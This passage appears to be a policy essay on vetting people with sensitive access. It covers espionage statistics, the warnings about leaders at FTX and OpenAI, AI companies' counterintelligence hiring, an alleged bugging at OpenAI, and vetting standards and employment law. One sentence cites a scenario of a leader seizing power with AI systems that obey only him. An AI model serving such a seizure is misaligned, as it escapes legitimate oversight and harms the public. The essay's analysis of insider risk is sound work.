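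Statistics about warning signs need more caution than they usually get. In one study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried a supervisor or colleague. But the study looked only at saboteurs, and many harmless employees may have worried a colleague too. *A Worst Practices Guide* collects failures chosen because they are instructive, so it can't be used to estimate how often vetting goes wrong.

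### Why few betrayals come to light

Very few people with security clearances are known to have spied. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* estimates that more than 20 million Americans have held clearances since the Second World War, and puts the rate of espionage at about one in 100,000. The rate is below one in 140,000 if it includes only the 138 spies who held a clearance when they began spying.

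Good screening would produce a low rate of spying, but how much of a low rate is due to screening depends heavily on how many people are rejected. Nobody knows the real validity of clearance decisions, but suppose it were .30 and one applicant in 100,000 would become a spy. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for the AI company with ten offenders, rejecting 0.22% of applicants would stop only about 6% of the spies, while rejecting 8.5%, as the CIA did, would stop almost half.

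Deterrence could matter more than detection. People with something to hide may never apply, and those who hold a clearance may stay honest because they fear prison. Locked rooms, inventories and limits on who can see which files also help. Most people probably don't want to betray their country, whether or not anyone investigates them.

Some spies also remain undiscovered. Montes reported to Cuba for 17 years, John Walker sold Navy secrets for about 20, and Myers and his wife spied for 30. So a count of known cases at almost any time in the last half century would have missed some active spies.

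Even a government that tried to separate these explanations would find it very difficult. The 138 cases average about two a year. If a reform halved that rate, researchers would expect about ten cases in the next decade, compared with 20 in the decade before. A difference of that size could still be due to chance, and many of the cases would not surface until much later. Rejected applicants can't serve as a comparison group, because they never get the secrets that would tempt them.

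Researchers could learn more from smaller offences, such as taking classified papers home. If the government assigned files to adjudicators at random, some borderline applicants would get a lenient adjudicator and others a strict one. Comparing how often the people each adjudicator approved later broke the rules would show whether strictness keeps out rule-breakers, though not whether it keeps out spies.

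### Continuous vetting and AI

For decades, people with Top Secret clearances faced a new investigation every five years and little checking in between, apart from what they reported about themselves. Some convicted spies said they had seen the five years between investigations as an opportunity, and some planned to leave the government before the next one. The lack of checking between investigations was arguably the system's biggest weakness, because so many motives for spying arise after hiring.

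Continuous vetting is meant to close the gap. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records, and an alert about an arrest, for example, leads to further investigation. The agency then decides whether the person keeps the clearance. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the Defense Department's vetting agency has ended requests for the old periodic reinvestigations.

The early results were modest. Hakamaa, writing for a clearance job site, reports that a Defense Department programme with 1.1 million people enrolled led to 51 revocations between May 2016 and December 2017, or about one for every 22,000 people. Money, drugs and crime accounted for 90% of the alerts, and personal conduct for 0.3%. The checks rely on records, and an affair with a foreign student under a false name, like Bishop's, may not leave any.

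The Department of Homeland Security has since handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, taking 13 days on average to review them. It classed 2% of them, about 10,000, as high-risk. The government also tracks how many alerts contain something that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026). That is a sensible measure of what the computers add, though learning of an arrest sooner does not mean that espionage has been prevented.

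In 2026 the vetting agency was also using AI to speed up its work. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the result to a human. Faster checks would help because fewer people would need temporary access while their investigations were unfinished. But the claim is only about speed, which the government has measured poorly. GAO found that 86% of the timing data it examined was inaccurate, and much of the data Congress received for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

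*Seven Science-Based Commandments* argues that a valid statistical model of something as rare as espionage is not feasible, with only about 200 known cases to learn from. A modern language model doesn't need 200 examples to notice a contradiction in a person's file. But with so few known cases, nobody could check whether its warnings about future spies were right.

### People at the top

Very little of this record concerns leaders. Ten of the 85 spies in uniform whom Herbig studied were officers. The federal standards cover civilian, military and contract staff, but the law allows exceptions, mainly for elected leaders. Presidents and members of Congress receive secrets because of their office, without a clearance investigation.

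Appointed leaders go through vetting, but the people who apply the rules to them may also work for them, because each department's own adjudicators decide whether its staff can be trusted. NSABB expected students and junior researchers to be reluctant to report a senior scientist, and an official who receives an alert about the head of the agency has at least as much reason to hesitate. While he was director of the CIA, John Deutch kept highly sensitive classified material on an insecure computer connected to the internet. Bunn and Sagan attribute this to bad judgement rather than malice.

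Leaders can also overrule the safeguards. In 1984 Indian officials wanted to move Sikh bodyguards away from Prime Minister Indira Gandhi after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists. She refused because it would have looked bad politically, and two of the guards killed her.

The example closest to misconduct by an AI company's leaders involves managers who cheated on security tests. Wackenhut, a private contractor, guarded the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, and its pay depended partly on how well its guards did in mock attacks. Government inspectors found in 2004 that managors had been telling the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The company had received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Checks for debts, drug use and foreign contacts are poorly suited to finding managers like these, who had authorized access and deceived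 the agency judging their work.

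## Two cases of warnings about a leader: FTX and OpenAI

A leader can pass every background check while close colleagues have serious doubts. Colleagues privately warned others about the honesty of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. A jury has since convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Altman denies being dishonest, and no court has ruled on the accusations against him.

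### Alameda Research and FTX

Before FTX, Bankman-Fried ran Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that he and Tara Mac Aulay launched in 2017. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason to do the most good, and the founders planned to give half the profits to its causes. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, much of the early money came from two donors in the movement. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

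Within months, colleagues were alarmed. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm didn't know how much money it had and had no clear record of its trades. Another colleague said Bankman-Fried had taken "dangerous and egregious shortcuts" and often concealed them. Early executives believed he had broken an agreement that would have given him 40% of the firm. Two people said he had instead registered himself as its only owner.

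Four executives confronted Bankman-Fried in April 2018. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. They did not trust him to meet investors alone, and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered him a buyout if he resigned. He refused, so the rest of the management team quit, along with about half of the 30 employees.

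Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three leading effective altruists: Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism; Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's charitable fund; and Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TIME's sources say the movement's leaders played down the warnings or attributed them to ordinary start-up quarrels. In an email TIME reviewed, one senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

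This account comes largely from people who gave the warnings or sympathised with them. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time as head of the Centre. But the concerns had reached the movement, as Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported the week after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

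TIME does not describe any checks by Ding or Tallinn before they provided the money. One person told TIME that the Centre for Effective Altruism carried out an internal investigation involving Alameda in 2019, part of it conducted by MacAskill. He had been a friend of Bankman-Fried since 2013, so he was a poor choice of investigator. Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019, but the Centre did not tell TIME why.

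Elon Musk made a much quicker check in 2022, while he was buying Twitter. MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, who was interested in joining the purchase. "You vouch for him?" Musk texted. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied. That year, FTX's charitable fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. The money may not have affected his answer, but an assessor would want to know about it.

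FTX collapsed in November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He had argued that he could have repaid customers in full. The judges found that this didn't matter given the "robust" evidence of his role, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports.

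The verdict does not prove every complaint from 2018. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, and nobody who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 had warned of a specific crime. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee points out that people who left before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper relationship with Alameda. They did know about Alameda's accounts. Bouscal said that Bankman-Fried kept the firm's own capital and its trading capital in one pool. The SEC later alleged that he had not meaningfully distinguished between FTX customers' money and Alameda's.

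### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

At OpenAI, some of the complaints were about management rather than honesty. In September 2022 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote a memo for Altman alone, saying that constant panic about projects and goals was creating "chaos and churn". The Standard's *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* reports that the memo became public at a 2026 trial.

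Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was both chief scientist and a director, went further. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He said that in 2023 he discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and that one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked for screenshots.

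Sutskever sent the three directors a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticizing Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chairman. Sutskever kept the discussions from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make them "disappear".

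On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, who then quit.

Hundreds of employees then signed an open letter demanding that both men return. OpenAI's lawyers later said they were the vast majority of the company. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he did so to save the company from destruction. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, also backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Even Murati moved to rehire him, as Fortune (2023) reported. The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

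On 8 December, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, the company published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

In the summary, OpenAI states that the old board's announcement accurately described its reasons. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The board acted within its powers, the summary adds, but it acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new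 board expressed full confidence in him.

These conclusions don't settle whether Altman was honest, though his supporters and critics can both quote them. The board could have described its reasons accurately and still been wrong about him, and conduct that doesn't require dismissal may still be dishonest. The full report might show what WilmerHale thought of particular allegations, but the public has only a summary from OpenAI, which employs Altman.

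### The New Yorker investigation and the Musk trial

In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about agreements that barred departing staff from ever disparaging the company. Fortune (2025) notes that Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. Markov also inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important matters. Experiments on honesty give only modest support to this kind of inference.

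In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, using memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Altman gave the reporters several on-the-record interviews. One blogger wrote in Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* that Altman did not seem to remember much about the incidents.

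Altman and OpenAI answered similar accusations in court a few weeks later. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its non-profit mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the old board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight.

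Murati's testimony was more specific. Asked whether she thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she said "Not always". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) also reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of offering "character assassination" instead of evidence. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Musk's lawyers also raised Altman's billions of dollars of investments in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman replied that he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict of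 interest, and Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts.

Most of these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies of their own, Achiam worked for OpenAI, and Taylor chairs its board. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever also had reasons to favor OpenAI, since he still had a financial interest in it and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

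On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

### Which methods would have found the warnings

An integrity test would probably have added little in either case. Both men could easily have worked out the desired answers, and no questionnaire can establish what Altman told Murati about the lawyers.

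The usefulness of interviews would have depended on what the interviewer already knew. Bankman-Fried's colleagues worried about what he would tell investors in person, so a good impression in a meeting meant little. But an investor who had heard about the walkout could have asked him why half the staff left, then asked those who left the same question. Altman has answered questions about his honesty under oath, but a dishonest executive would have given the same answer as an honest one.

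Referees chosen by the leader would have been favourable, as MacAskill was in his reply to Musk. Altman could name hundreds of employees who wanted him back. But neither their support nor Achiam's contradicts Murati's testimony, because a chief executive can be honest with almost everyone and still mislead the few people who could stop him.

A search of public records would not have helped much either. The dispute at Alameda ended in resignations, and many of its details stayed private until after FTX collapsed. Public records of the Musk case include sworn accusations against Altman, but the verdict was about a missed deadline.

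Confidential reports from colleagues produced a warning in both cases. At Alameda they would have been easy to obtain. An assessor who picked three of the 30 employees at random would have had about an 89% chance of including someone who left in the walkout. Several of the people who left had seen the accounting problems themselves. They had discussed their complaints with one another, so their reports were not fully independent, but an accountant could have checked the most serious ones.

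The evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo was weaker than its length suggests. He testified that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. She had also told him a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented to Murati. Sutskever said it "didn't occur to" him to approach the people the memo named.

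He also did not know whether the model in that dispute had gone through the safety review. This may help explain how WilmerHale could find that product safety was not behind the dismissal. The complaint was that Altman had lied about the review, which would damage trust even if the model was safe.

None of this shows that the allegations were false. Murati has since repeated some of them under oath. At least one came from Sutskever's own experience; he said Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. But much of the memo depended on the accuracy of one informant, and the board dismissed Altman without hearing his side. Sutskever now calls second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

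### Whether anyone could act

The effective altruists who heard the warnings about Bankman-Fried had no authority over Alameda, but they could have refused his money, declined to recommend him or asked to see the accounts. Any of these might have mattered, because his standing in the movement protected him. One early employee told TIME that his standing discouraged people who hoped to work for the movement's organisations from speaking out.

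One person who had worked closely with MacAskill blamed the leaders' inaction on a desire for Bankman-Fried's money. The leaders may also have been unsure which side to believe, since the accusers alleged no specific crime. In that case, it would have been sensible to ask for an independent audit. The request might not have prevented the fraud, because Bankman-Fried could have refused and looked for other backers, but a refusal would have been informative.

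His colleagues could do little except resign, and when they did, the firm lost his main critics. He moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a small group of close allies. Anyone who later asked only current staff about him would have missed the people with the most to report.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not keep him from returning. Executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless he came back. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

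The board's secrecy had stopped Altman from organising resistance before the vote. It also meant that employees heard a grave accusation from the board without warning or evidence. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He told the lawyers that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

A longer inquiry might have persuaded more of the staff, but it could also have given Altman time to change the board, whose membership was already in question. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

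### The limits of these cases

Both cases became famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such warnings are right. Suppose that 1,000 people run young companies and 20 of them will commit a major fraud. Colleagues privately accuse some of the 1,000 of lying:

| | Will commit a major fraud | Will not |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accused them of lying | 16 | 98 |
| No such accusation | 4 | 882 |

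A journalist who investigated only the frauds would find an earlier accusation in 80% of them, but just 14% of the accused leaders commit fraud. An accusation is still useful because it raises the estimated risk of fraud from 2% to 14%, which is enough to justify a close look at the accounts. Some of the other 98 accused leaders may also have lied without committing fraud.

Nobody knows how often warnings about a leader are right, or how often dishonest leaders go unnoticed. Leaders seldom become news when colleagues wrongly accuse them or when a board quietly investigates them and finds them honest. A collection of ignored warnings also leaves out dishonest leaders who never aroused suspicion.

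Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In 2018, the missing trading records at Alameda could have been a sign of either fraud or a badly organised start-up, but anyone who knows what happened to FTX will read them as a sign of fraud. The planning document from April 2018 is better evidence than interviews from after the collapse because its writers could not have known what would happen, although the reporters who chose passages from it already knew.

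For Altman, there is no comparable outcome to judge the warnings by. Sutskever's memo will seem prophetic if OpenAI's leadership is later caught in a serious deception, but otherwise many people will probably remember it as office politics.

Researchers could get a fairer picture by recording accusations when colleagues make them and then following every accused leader. Mass resignations would be a good place to start because they are hard to hide. The accusations behind them are usually confidential, so researchers would need help from former employees or the law firms that investigate such disputes.

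## How AI companies vet staff with sensitive access

AI companies vet their staff mainly to stop spies and thieves, not to find dishonest leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired dozens of people for this kind of security work since 2024, some from intelligence agencies, but neither company says much about how it decides whom to trust. The best-known case so far is an alleged bugging at OpenAI. A check at hiring would probably have found little in that case, but tighter limits on access might have helped.

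### What the companies disclose

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. "Strict" could describe anything from a criminal records search to months of interviews. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish what its checks include or how many people fail them.

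Anthropic is more specific about the threat. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, it told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign governments and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Vetting applicants is well suited to catching false identities, because an employer can check a passport or call a university, but it does little about pressure applied after hiring.

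The jobs described in Huxiu's Chinese-language article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) mostly involve investigating current employees, not screening applicants. Anthropic's internal-risk investigators, according to the article, handle alerts from monitoring software, look into whether outsiders are targeting employees, and conduct "sensitive interviews" with staff. OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator with a US security clearance and at least eight years' experience, at a salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024 it had asked for three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000.

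The most widely quoted figures on hiring come from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Reuters compiled them, and *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) repeats them. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025. These hires probably include engineers who watch for hackers outside the company, although Huxiu treats them all as mole-hunters. The figures also don't show whether the number of investigators has grown faster than the number of employees they watch.

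Both companies have also recruited former senior officials. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran, its head of corporate security, and Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, to an advisory council on national security. These people know how foreign intelligence services recruit spies. But the CIA and FBI took years to catch Ames and Hanssen in their own ranks, so people with careers in intelligence can still fail to spot a traitor.

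Some of the new precautions limit physical access and don't require anyone to judge character. Constantin reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and separate meeting areas in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where its most advanced AI group works.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. OpenAI believes someone installed the device about two days before staff found it. Prosecutors say cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was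 not authorized to take part in meetings there.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI says it has found no proof that he took customer data or source code.

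In October the judge kept Alfozan in custody, partly because he had planned a one-way trip to Saudi Arabia. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that, according to his lawyers, he bought the tickets for his paternity leave more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the bug. On 24 November the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying that there was "no spy story" at present (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that nobody should assume their investigation is complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

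Even if the charge is true, an ordinary check at hiring would probably have found nothing alarming. Alfozan's lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. He had also worked at Meta. Prosecutors say he has two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a member of the royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. But many immigrants have a bank account in their home country, and AI engineers get plenty of job offers. If the contact began after July 2025, no check at hiring could have found it. If the charge is false, a company that rejected him as a security risk would have made a mistake.

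Limits on access look more useful. A conference room open only to authorised staff would have been harder to bug, whoever did it. Monitoring might also have helped. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An alert about those searches could have led someone to ask him why he wanted to know, though a Saudi employee might also look up such a visit out of curiosity. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who also concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach.

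Some former employees had been asking for such controls for years. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The code's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

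OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared code does not include the model weights. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach, and one said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, before anyone found the recorder. The five people are anonymous and may have grievances, but OpenAI's decision to restrict access suggests that the concern had some basis.

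### The costs of watching staff

Monitoring staff also has problems. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers on 1 October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. During a leak inquiry, company investigators had looked at the researchers' personal phones and learned that the three had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. The messages were gone, and all three deny leaking anything. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

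It isn't clear who is right, but the investigators who look for leaks work for the same executives whom a whistleblower might want to report. Monitoring software may not distinguish an employee who tells a regulator that the chief executive has misled the board from one who is selling secrets. Companies could reduce this conflict of interest by letting independent directors decide cases that involve critics of management.

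Vetting also creates records that a thief could use to blackmail staff. Huxiu describes a security test in which an outside firm's AI agent attacked the personnel, customer and IT software that Anthropic buys from suppliers. In under 12 hours, the agent reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about the company's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test reached only a limited set of systems and no model weights or code. A company that records its engineers' debts, affairs and foreign relatives in similar software would risk exposing those details in such an attack.

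### The Security Level 5 standard

The most detailed public proposal for vetting AI staff is part of the Security Level 5 standard of May 2026. The name refers to the highest of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The group behind the standard, the SL5 Task Force, works with about 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies. It says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it thinks current best practice falls short of that level.

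The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* covers people with unescorted access to the protected areas that hold model weights. It sorts them into five tiers by the sensitivity of their access, with deeper vetting at each higher tier. The company repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive role or when continuous monitoring turns up something worrying. Anyone who starts work before their vetting is complete needs extra safeguards in the meantime.

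Screening people every 13 months instead of every 18 shortens the average wait for the next screening by only two and a half months. If someone runs into debt or comes under pressure at a random point between screenings, the next one is on average nine months away in the lowest tier and six and a half in the highest. Had OpenAI screened Alfozan under these rules when he joined, his next screening would have been due in August 2026 in the highest tier, before the alleged bugging, but in January 2027 in the lowest. An engineer who wasn't allowed into executive meetings might not have been in any tier, because the rules cover access to weights, not conversations.

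Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a simpler scale, mainly for foreign staff:

| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Legal status and official lists of restricted people |
| People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities | A closer look at contacts with certain foreign countries |
| The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review under rules like those for security clearances, and continuous vetting |

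Both schemes apply the deepest checks where one person could do the most harm, which makes sense when false positives have serious consequences. Neither comes with evidence that the deeper checks predict misconduct.

The SL5 Task Force is unsure that companies can do this vetting alone. It calls vetting at the highest tiers "an active area of research" and offers two options. A company could run the five tiers privately, preferably with information from the government, or it could enter a formal partnership in which officials investigate and judge its staff. The Task Force thinks the partnership would give the strongest assurance, but it might need new legal authority. One likely advantage is that officials can search intelligence files, which would help catch an applicant whom a foreign service has already recruited, but not the more common kind of spy, who starts spying after being hired.

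### Government help under Memorandum 11

In early June 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It told the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to help willing companies secure their most advanced models. According to Just Security, the memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help. The phrase could cover anything from a name check to a full clearance investigation. Just Security suggests that the government keep the secret information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

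This would spare companies from having to handle intelligence, but they would have to act on advice they couldn't check. They may also doubt how much help will come. Some executives already call the government's counterintelligence assistance one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the administration has disbanded a federal strike force against technology theft.

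Government vetting would also give officials influence over who works on the most powerful models. This could help keep out foreign spies, but it could also help a leader abuse power. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a leader who seizes power with AI systems that obey only him. The staff most likely to refuse such a leader might also be the ones whose loyalty his officials question. Letting staff appeal vetting decisions to someone outside the administration would be a partial safeguard.

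### Limits in employment law

Most leading American AI companies are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers outside investigators' reports on a person's character or way of life. An employer requesting a report must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the disclosures could reveal to a possible spy what investigators know. It suggests that Congress override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs.

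The right to a copy of the report also protects honest candidates. Investigators sometimes confuse people who share a name, and a candidate who never sees the report can't correct the mistake. An exemption from this right would be easier to defend if an independent reviewer could see the evidence in the candidate's place.

Federal law is a larger obstacle to polygraphs. Huxiu reports that the security chief of Verkada, a security company, advises firms whose work affects national security to examine applicants' finances and social media and, if necessary, to use a polygraph. But the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to ask applicants or staff to take one. The main exception that might help an AI company applies after a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage. The employer may then ask an employee to take the test if that person had access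 and is reasonably suspected of involvement, but it may not dismiss anyone on the result alone. AI companies lose little because of this law, since polygraphs work poorly as a general screen. The law does not cover written integrity tests.

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from requiring a medical examination before offering someone a job, and a psychological test designed to detect mental disorders can count as one. A company that wanted to copy the psychological evaluations used for nuclear personnel would have to make a conditional offer first and give the same evaluation to everyone entering that kind of job.

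### Nationality and conduct

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their national origin, and immigration law bars much discrimination based on citizenship. Both make exceptions where the government restricts who may hold a job. An AI company that refused all Saudi or Chinese applicants on its own initiative would probably be breaking the law.

The US government restricts some work by nationality. Under its export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended this logic to whole models, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all of them, and its foreign staff also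 lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether.

One serious argument for considering nationality in vetting is that foreign intelligence services often approach people from their own countries and can threaten relatives who still live there. An engineer may have done nothing wrong before such a threat, so a review of past conduct would not reveal the risk in time.

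But excluding foreign nationals would exclude far more harmless people than offenders. Take the earlier example of 1,000 people with sensitive access, ten of whom would commit serious abuse. Suppose 400 are foreign nationals and, purely for illustration, that they are three times as likely as citizens to be offenders. Removing all 400 would remove about seven offenders and 393 harmless people. If citizens replaced them, the company would have between five and six offenders instead of ten. If foreign nationals were no more likely to offend than citizens, replacing them would still leave the company with ten. Nobody seems to have published data showing which case is closer to the truth.

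A ban on foreign nationals could severely harm research. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them would take their skills to competitors overseas. The ban would also have missed Alfozan, because export law treats permanent residents like citizens. Some alleged thefts have no stated link to a foreign state. For example, OpenAI has accused a former employee of taking files about an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

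Rules for military technology offer a more precise test. They sometimes let a company share technical data with foreign staff after checking for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business with those countries' agents. An AI company could ask the same questions of everyone with the same access, including citizens. The retired American officer Benjamin Bishop gave secrets to a Chinese student, and that contact mattered far more than his nationality.

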